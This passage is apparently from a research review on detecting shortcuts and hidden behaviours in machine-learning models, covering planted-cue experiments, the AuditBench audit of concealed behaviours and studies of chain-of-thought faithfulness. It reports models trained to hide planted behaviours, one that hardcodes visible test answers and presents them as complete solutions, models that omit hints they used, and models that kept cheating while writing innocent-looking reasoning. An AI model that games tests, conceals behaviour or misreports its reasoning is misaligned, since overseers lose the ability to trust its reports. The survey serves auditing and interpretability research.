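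*RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that adds signs of disease to normal chest X-rays. Adding one disease changed the predictions for other diseases in every model tested. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The paper calls this likely evidence of shortcuts. But some diseases occur together, and a generator that has learned this may add signs of both. The generator may also leave traces in the image, so a fair control would be an X-ray it has redrawn without adding a disease.

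These methods suit objects with a definite place in the image. Weng and colleagues think theirs could be extended to cues spread over the whole image, but such edits would be hard to verify. For example, a generator could alter an X-ray until a network changed its prediction of the patient's race. Since nobody knows which features of an X-ray indicate race to the network, nobody could confirm that the edit had left the signs of disease unchanged.

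## Tests on models with a shortcut planted on purpose

When the cues behind a prediction are unknown, as with models that predict race from X-rays, nobody can check whether a detection method has found the right ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They pick a cue, alter the training data so that the cue predicts a label, train the model, and check whether the detection method finds the cue. Weng and colleagues did this when they varied the share of diseased patients with pacemakers.

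The answer key is correct only if the model learned to use the planted cue. Altering the training data makes the cue available, but the builders still have to show that the model depends on it.

### Made-up words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in the training data of two kinds of text classifier, BERT and the older LSTM network. They used short and long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest shortcut, a single made-up word decided the label. In the second, that word decided the label only if another made-up word was also present. In the third, the order of two made-up words decided the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a shorter account with the same title, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes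 first. With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its positive label.

Bastings and colleagues tested whether their models had learned the planted rule. On new texts that contained the made-up words and were labelled by the rule, every model was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The rule ignored what the reviews said, so about half of the labels on the film reviews contradicted the review. A model with a nearly perfect score must therefore have followed the made-up words even when the review contradicted them. On ordinary texts, average accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points, so a standard test would have missed the shortcut.

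The researchers then tested salience methods, which score each word by how much it contributed to the answer. Precision is the share of the planted words that a method ranks at the top, counting one place for a single word and two for a pair. These are the results for short film reviews, with one good setting for each method:

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
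|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first three methods need the model's gradients, but LIME needs only the model's outputs. It masks random sets of words in up to 3,000 copies of a text, then fits a linear model to the original model's predictions for those copies.

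The best method for BERT was the worst for pairs of words in the LSTM. Plain gradients can evidently fail in practice, even though the impossibility theorems for attribution do not cover them. LIME was more consistent: with the setting in the table, its precision never fell below 0.59 for either model on any of the three datasets, while each of the other methods fell below 0.5 at least once. This consistency is encouraging for an investigator with black-box access, although 3,000 queries per text may be expensive. With only 100 copies per text, LIME's precision for ordered pairs in long reviews fell from 0.71 to 0.44 on BERT.

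Small choices mattered for the other methods too. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of measuring its overall size, lowered precision from nearly 1 to about 0.4. All these figures come from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### When the user does not know the cue

Bastings and colleagues scored each method on texts that contained the planted words, and they knew how many words to look for. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut has neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

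To check that a network used the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how many switched to the cue's class. This flip rate counts changes in one direction only. They classified a network as relying on the cue if the rate was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The check needs only the network's outputs, so anyone who already suspected the tag could run it on a black box. An explanation method would be most useful to someone who didn't yet suspect a particular cue.

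The explanation methods in the study all needed access to the network's internals, and four of them produced heatmaps of the important pixels. When a network relied on the tag and the image contained it, these heatmaps usually highlighted the tag. The heatmaps were unreliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The heatmaps also gave false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the average score was 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the network that ignored it, so a user could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the network used it.

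Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue when the image lacks it. Their figures support this only indirectly. For three of the four methods, heatmaps from the two kinds of network differed on images without the tag, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. But this difference does not tell the user what the cue is, and someone with only one network has no normal network to compare it with.

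The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people more cautious about the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it. One group that saw explanations also gave the sound classifier a median rating of 3.

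Even among people who had been warned, only one group had a median below 3 for the faulty classifier. That group saw scores for how much the network relied on named concepts, including the planted cue. This method works only if somebody has already thought of the cue and supplied examples of it.

### Signs that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut that people cannot see. They also criticise the similarity scores. In a test with artificial heatmaps, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 for finding a known cue, and pure noise 0.965.

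Their alternative replaces the human user with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 200 networks to recognise simple shapes, 100 that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to teach the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

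On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps from Integrated Gradients. It was almost as accurate when the picture lacked the cue and came from a class that the cue had never accompanied. People could see no obvious sign of a shortcut in those cases. On simpler flat shapes, its overall accuracy with heatmaps was between 72% and 83%. With lists of influential training examples instead of heatmaps, its accuracy was between 68% and 89% across both sets of pictures.

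This answers only part of the objection. The explanations did contain information about the shortcut, but the classifier learned to detect it from 140 networks already known to have the shortcut or not, half of which had that same cue. An auditor who has one suspect network and no idea of the cue has no such training set. The classifier may also have picked up other effects of training on altered images, which would not help identify the cue. Cardozo and colleagues, like Adebayo and colleagues, also tested explanations that need access to the model's internals.

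### Actor names in film reviews

A planted shortcut can also help link a model's behavior to its internal workings. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify excerpts from film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones. A planted name appeared in only 72 (0.3%) of the 24,862 reviews in each training set.

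They then tested about 10,000 reviews in three versions, with the original actor, the "good" actor or the "bad" actor. These are counterfactual edits that change nothing but the name. The model's accuracy, averaged over four training runs, was:

| Review | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. Accuracy fell by 11 points when the name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and by 72 points when it appeared in 1%. At 1%, the model misclassified almost every review with the misleading name. A cue that is very rare in the training data can therefore still control the answer when it appears.

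To find which parts of the model used the planted name, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a positive review that named the "bad" actor, then again with a random name of the same length in its place. They copied the activity of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's preference between the two labels changed. A few attention heads in the late layers had the largest direct effect. One of them attended more strongly to the planted name than to random names and pushed the answer towards "negative". The heads relied on information about the name that earlier layers had added, especially the first layer.

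If this route fully explained the shortcut, copying its activity from a run with the "bad" actor into a run with a random name would reproduce the whole effect. Copying it reproduced just over half of the effect on positive reviews and about 69% of the effect on negative ones, so other parts of the network also contribute. Switching off the heads reduced the average harm from a misleading name from about 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. This is good evidence for the strongest of the three claims about a shortcut, and experiments on outputs alone could not have provided it.

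Internal access did less to improve detection. Eshuijs and colleagues built a new attribution method from their findings about the heads and compared it with LIME and Integrated Gradients. The new method and LIME ranked the planted name above random names about equally well, and both beat Integrated Gradients. The new method separated the scores more widely, making a threshold easier to choose, and it needed one run of the model per text, while LIME needed 3,000. But Eshuijs and colleagues developed and tested it on the same kind of shortcut.

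### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

The planted cues so far were words or marks that led to a particular label. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) planted more complicated behaviours in conversational language models. The collection contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Hidden behaviours include more than shortcuts. A model that always flatters its users, for example, need not depend on any particular cue. Other behaviours in the collection are closer to shortcuts. One model gives only favourable feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treats everyone else normally. Another writes programs that contain the answers to the visible test cases and presents these programs as complete solutions.

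Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess when questioned. The milder version of this training used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger version also penalised confessions. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

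The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent could always use ordinary chat, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Needs internal access | Success rate |
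|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with helper model | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening is fixed, with helper model | no | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all of the target's responses. Without the helper, the agent often failed to use the tools it had. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The best tools needed no access to the target's internals, but they needed control over the raw input, which many chat services do not allow.

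How a model was trained affected the agent's success as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with milder concealment training, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Since its overall average was 58.0%, its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. Much of this tool's advantage may come from prompting a model to reproduce documents like those it was trained on, and a model that learned a shortcut from ordinary examples would have no such documents to reproduce.

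Tools that examined or changed the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy evidence could distract agents, and that agents could fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A more capable agent might therefore get more out of the same tools.

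These success rates measure discovery more than confirmation. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full marks, so we learn little from the score about how often it would wrongly attribute a behaviour to a model. In some runs the agent did test its guess. When it used a tool that made the model that favours Anthropic researchers write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, which is a counterfactual edit. With this tool and a helper, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so with ordinary chat alone.

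### Whether the planted behaviour is there

If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who misses it has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models to find ones with behaviours clear enough to test a new detection method. They registered their criteria in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time, and its rate had to be clearly more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Seven of the 13 passed.

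The other six may still have learned something. They include the models that flatter users and defer to their mistakes, and an ordinary language model may do both often enough to make a 20-point margin hard to reach. Another of the six favours Russian interests and another tends to promote itself, and their makers describe both behaviours as subtle. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only whether each behaviour was stronger than in the original model, which is an easier test to pass.

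The 13 screened models were also smaller than those behind AuditBench's main results. All were versions of Qwen3 14B, trained on conversations and then with the stronger concealment method. Nobody has applied the same criteria to the Llama models. But those with the same combination of training were the hardest to audit, so weak behaviour may explain some of the agent's failures on them.

Passing the screen does not prove that a model depends on a cue either. Kane and colleagues wrote matched prompts, such as the same request for feedback from someone at Anthropic and from someone at OpenAI, but neither criterion required the model to respond differently to the two. A model that praised everyone's work could therefore have passed the screen for favouring Anthropic researchers.

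Training can also introduce behavior that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models sometimes continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who had correctly reported the fault earlier would have been marked wrong, because it was not in the answer key.

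### Planted and natural shortcuts compared

Planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than natural ones. The made-up words in the study by Bastings and colleagues appeared nowhere else in the data and determined the label perfectly. A natural cue such as "never" has a meaning, often appears with other cues and predicts the label only some of the time. When Eshuijs and colleagues let 10% of the reviews that named a planted actor have the opposite label, the average harm from a misleading name fell from 33 points to 19. Sheshadri and colleagues say that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged from general training.

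Other features of these experiments make the task harder. AuditBench models were trained to conceal their planted behavior, unlike a classifier that relies on negation words. A planted actor's name is also rare in ordinary reviews, so an investigator who tested a random sample might never find it, but could easily confirm the shortcut once someone suggested it. Many natural shortcuts rely on common cues, so ordinary data contain plenty of examples.

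Kane and colleagues provide some evidence that one method can work on both kinds. They train a small, randomly chosen share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster than a control. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening from the original Qwen model. It requires the ability to train the model.

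They then tried the method on a larger, unaltered Qwen model. An earlier search through many prompts had found that this model sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the model's parameters brought false claims about code to 64% of the level that full training produced, and the other two behaviours to 0%. The method also distinguished a Gemma model known to express distress after repeated failures from two models that do not.

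Kane and colleagues do not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. They could check it on natural models only because other researchers had already found the behaviours by prompting. Any comparison between planted and natural cases is biased in this way, because it leaves out the natural shortcuts that nobody has found yet, which are the hardest to find.

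## The model's own account of its reasons

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. If it always gave their real reasons, an investigator could find natural shortcuts by reading it, but some of the experiments described earlier give reason for caution. Models described images that nobody had given them, and made hiring decisions that depended on an applicant's gender while seldom mentioning it. To judge how reliable this text is as evidence, researchers need cases in which they already know what influenced the answer.

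### Adding a hint to the question

Researchers usually create such cases by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, that is evidence that its answer depends on the hint, as with any other counterfactual edit. The researchers then check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. The share of switches in which it does, called the acknowledgement rate, indicates how far to trust the model's reasoning when nobody has edited the input.

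In early tests, models often did not mention the shortcuts they had used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

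Rates for newer models are higher but vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on who does the scoring. One method accepted any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer:

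| Hint | Switches | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion produced the largest disagreement. A model can mention that opinion but still present the answer as its own work, for example by writing that it will solve the problem independently and then reaching the professor's answer.

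Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question once per condition, and even a harmless rewording can change an answer. In a sixth condition, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, 186 of about 5,976 answers changed to that option. If chance changes were this common under every hint, they would make up 29% of the 650 switches in the first row of the table. The hint would not have influenced those answers, so there would be nothing to acknowledge, and excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

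Commercial chatbots have done worse on medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that wrong hints changed 72–82% of answers. Claude acknowledged the hints in about half of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open models, words referring to the hint appeared in the reasoning in 88% of cases where the hint influenced the answer, but in the final answer in only 33%. An investigator who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of these references.

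### Cues that arrive indirectly

A planted hint is usually blunt and sits in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler cues on 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The cues revealed a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. Some stated it outright, and others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. The study measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that matched the preference.

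All 15 models stated such a decision more often when the cue was explicit, and more often when it came from the user than from a tool. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

Part of this gap could come from coincidental matches. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match half of them. Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of answers matched the cue. Gema and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the model had been noncommittal without a cue, which reduces coincidental matches but does not eliminate them. If cues from tools have less influence, a larger share of their matches will be coincidences, and in those cases the model made no decision to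 follow the cue that it could report.

### What a mention is worth, and what silence is worth

Most hint experiments count only the cases in which the hint mattered, but an investigator needs to know how often models credit a cue both when it changed the answer and when it made no difference. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Would this change your answer?*. They sampled each model ten times with a cue and ten times without, and kept questions on which the cue had either a large effect or almost none. In both groups, the model's answer agreed with the cue. They then asked the model why it had given that answer.

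On general-knowledge questions, the large model Qwen3.5-397B's explanations named the cue as a reason in 38% of the 150 cases where the cue had mattered and in 3% of the 150 where it had not. For this model, an explanation that named the cue was therefore strong evidence of dependence, since the cue had mattered in about 93% of such cases. An explanation that left the cue out was only weak evidence against dependence, because the cue had still mattered in 39% of those cases, compared with 50% of the whole set.

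A model's failure to cite a cue as a reason can also be uninformative. When the cue was the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, the same model never cited it, whether or not the opinion had affected its answer. The wording of the question also matters. The smaller Qwen3-8B cited cues as reasons in at most 9% of its open explanations, but when Karvonen and colleagues asked whether removing the cue would change its answer, it said yes nearly every time, even when removing the cue would have made no difference.

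Models do not reliably report influences from their own reasoning either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which inserting text into models' reasoning changed their answers. Most models rarely acknowledged this influence when asked. Qwen3-235B acknowledged plausible insertions about 71% of the time, but extreme ones only 17.9%.

### Committing to an answer too early

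Another approach is to measure when the model settles on its answer, regardless of what its reasoning contains. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, start from the idea that a model's confidence should grow as it solves a problem but be high from the start if the model is taking a shortcut.

They created three kinds of shortcut in small models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The first was an explicit hint, which for the mathematics problems was a professor's statement of the right answer. The second was an implicit hint, for which they trained models on questions whose index number was secretly the answer. For the third, they trained models with a faulty grader that also accepted any multiple of 5. They labelled a piece of reasoning a shortcut if the answer was right with the hint and wrong without it or, for the faulty grader, if the answer passed that grader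 but failed a correct one.

To measure confidence, they cut the reasoning off after each step, inserted the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, and recorded the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of one):

C = Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th possible token. C is 0 if the model is certain, and −1.39 if it is split evenly between four options. The final score is the area under the curve of C over the course of the reasoning, so it is highest when the model is confident early. These are the ranges of AUROC across the three models:

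| | Explicit hint | Implicit hint | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.78–0.83 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Predicting or explaining code | 0.64–0.71 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |

For comparison, GPT-4o read the reasoning and judged whether it was a shortcut. Its F1 scores were 0.59–0.66 on mathematics and 0.22–0.63 on code. If half of the examples were shortcuts, labeling every example a shortcut would give an F1 score of 0.67.

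The method needs token probabilities, the full reasoning, and permission to insert text into that reasoning. An investigator without the probabilities can sample several answers at each cut and see how often they agree. On mathematics, sampling worked about as well as using the probabilities for both the implicit hint and the faulty grader, but it took over ten times as long. Asking the models how confident they were did not work, and in several settings they reported less confidence when taking a shortcut.

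The answer key in this study is a behavioural test and has the weaknesses of such tests. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a certain problem half the time. If the researchers run each condition once, half of the model's correct answers with the hint will be followed by a wrong answer without it, and the rule will mislabel these as shortcuts. Such mislabelling is likely because Zhang and colleagues chose hard problems that another model could solve only some of the time. The rule also misses a shortcut when a model copies the hint but could have solved the problem anyway, since the model is then right with and without the hint. The faulty grader avoids the second run, but about one in five wrong whole numbers is a multiple of 5 by chance.

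These errors probably make the detector look worse than it is, because they mix ordinary reasoning into the shortcut group. Repeating each condition many times would remove most of the wrong labels that arise by chance. A harder problem in practice is that a model may be confident from the start because the question is easy. Early confidence suggests that the answer did not come from the written steps, but it doesn't identify which cue, if any, the model used.

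*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a related study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained detectors on a model's internal activity from before it had written any reasoning. The detectors predicted whether the model would use a hint, and did so as well as a language model that read the whole reasoning afterwards.

### Four criteria for a faithful account

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions that written reasoning must meet to count as a faithful explanation. Suppose a model is working out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 13 and the total is 30.

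- **Causal relevance:** each step matters, so replacing "13" with a different number should change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the steps. This fails if the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model answers 32 because of that line while presenting the result as its own calculation.
- **Completeness:** the text discloses every critical cause, which in that case includes the false line.
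- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning. This fails if the model writes 16 for the third side and then silently uses 13.

Barez and colleagues treat soundness less strictly in places, because a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example of an incomplete account when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features inside the model performed a calculation, while others worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer alone could not have revealed the difference, because both methods give 95.

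Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

That is only modest support, because the other measures may be no better. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken. On 3,066 chains of thought with known labels, most measures did little better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.70. An account that leaves out a cue doesn't help someone investigating that cue, whether the omission is a distortion or a harmless abbreviation.

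### When a task requires written reasoning

The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest for problems that the model cannot solve without writing. On a long calculation, it may need to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the process that produces the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be useful for monitoring in such cases. They cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models' reasoning revealed that they were cheating during training, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI.

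This argument applies least to simple shortcuts. A model can copy a professor's answer or react to the word "never" without any written work, so its text need not show that it did. But if a model reliably answers problems that it cannot solve without long calculations, and its text contains no such calculations, the answers probably came from somewhere else.

Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, so a benefit from extra text does not prove that its content matters. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that looked innocent, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning but kept cheating.

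Gema and colleagues tested how much a model's reasoning helps a judge detect whether the model tailored its answer to a preference. The judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, had an AUROC of about 0.7 with the conversation and final answer alone. Adding the reasoning raised this by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

### Testing an explanation by forecasting

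Hint experiments also become less informative as models improve, because hints mislead better models less often. An alternative is to judge an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Chen and colleagues proposed this test in 2023 and called the property counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) repeats their example, in which a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

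Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no predictions from short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and chose between outcomes in moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. They did this once knowing only the original answer, and once with its explanation as well. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

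gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the gain is 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Random variation in the models' answers made a perfect score impossible. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations.

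Much of this benefit did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, leaving about 90% of the benefit. The substitutes may have worked because models that give the same answer to such a case often weigh the same features.

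Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men. A reader who trusted the explanation would have ruled out gender as a cue. The swapped case is direct evidence that the model used gender, although one pair of answers could still differ by chance.

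Forecasting is harder when the behaviour is unusual. Karvonen and colleagues searched real conversations for surprising responses and tested possible causes with 5 to 15 edits each, sampling up to 30 responses per version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained the line of code `randomNum(10, 2)`, which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Renaming either one alone also removed most of the errors, so the shortcut largely required both names, like the program that needed both cues in a film review.

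They also used the results of these investigations to train models to explain such behaviour. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they described specific edits and were often wrong about the effects. Tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions. One tool's output described the cue and the behaviour separately in most cases, but identified the cue as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was.

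Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model can edit the input and see the result instead of predicting it. An explanation is therefore most useful to an investigator with black-box access as a suggestion of what to edit. If the explanation names a cue, and changing only that cue repeatedly changes the answer as predicted, the edits establish that the model depends on the cue.

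Even if a model's explanation perfectly predicted its answers, that would not establish how the model computes them. Two explanations that imply the same answers will score equally well, even if they describe different computations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the one would correctly predict its answer to any sum it gets right, but would still omit the lookup table.
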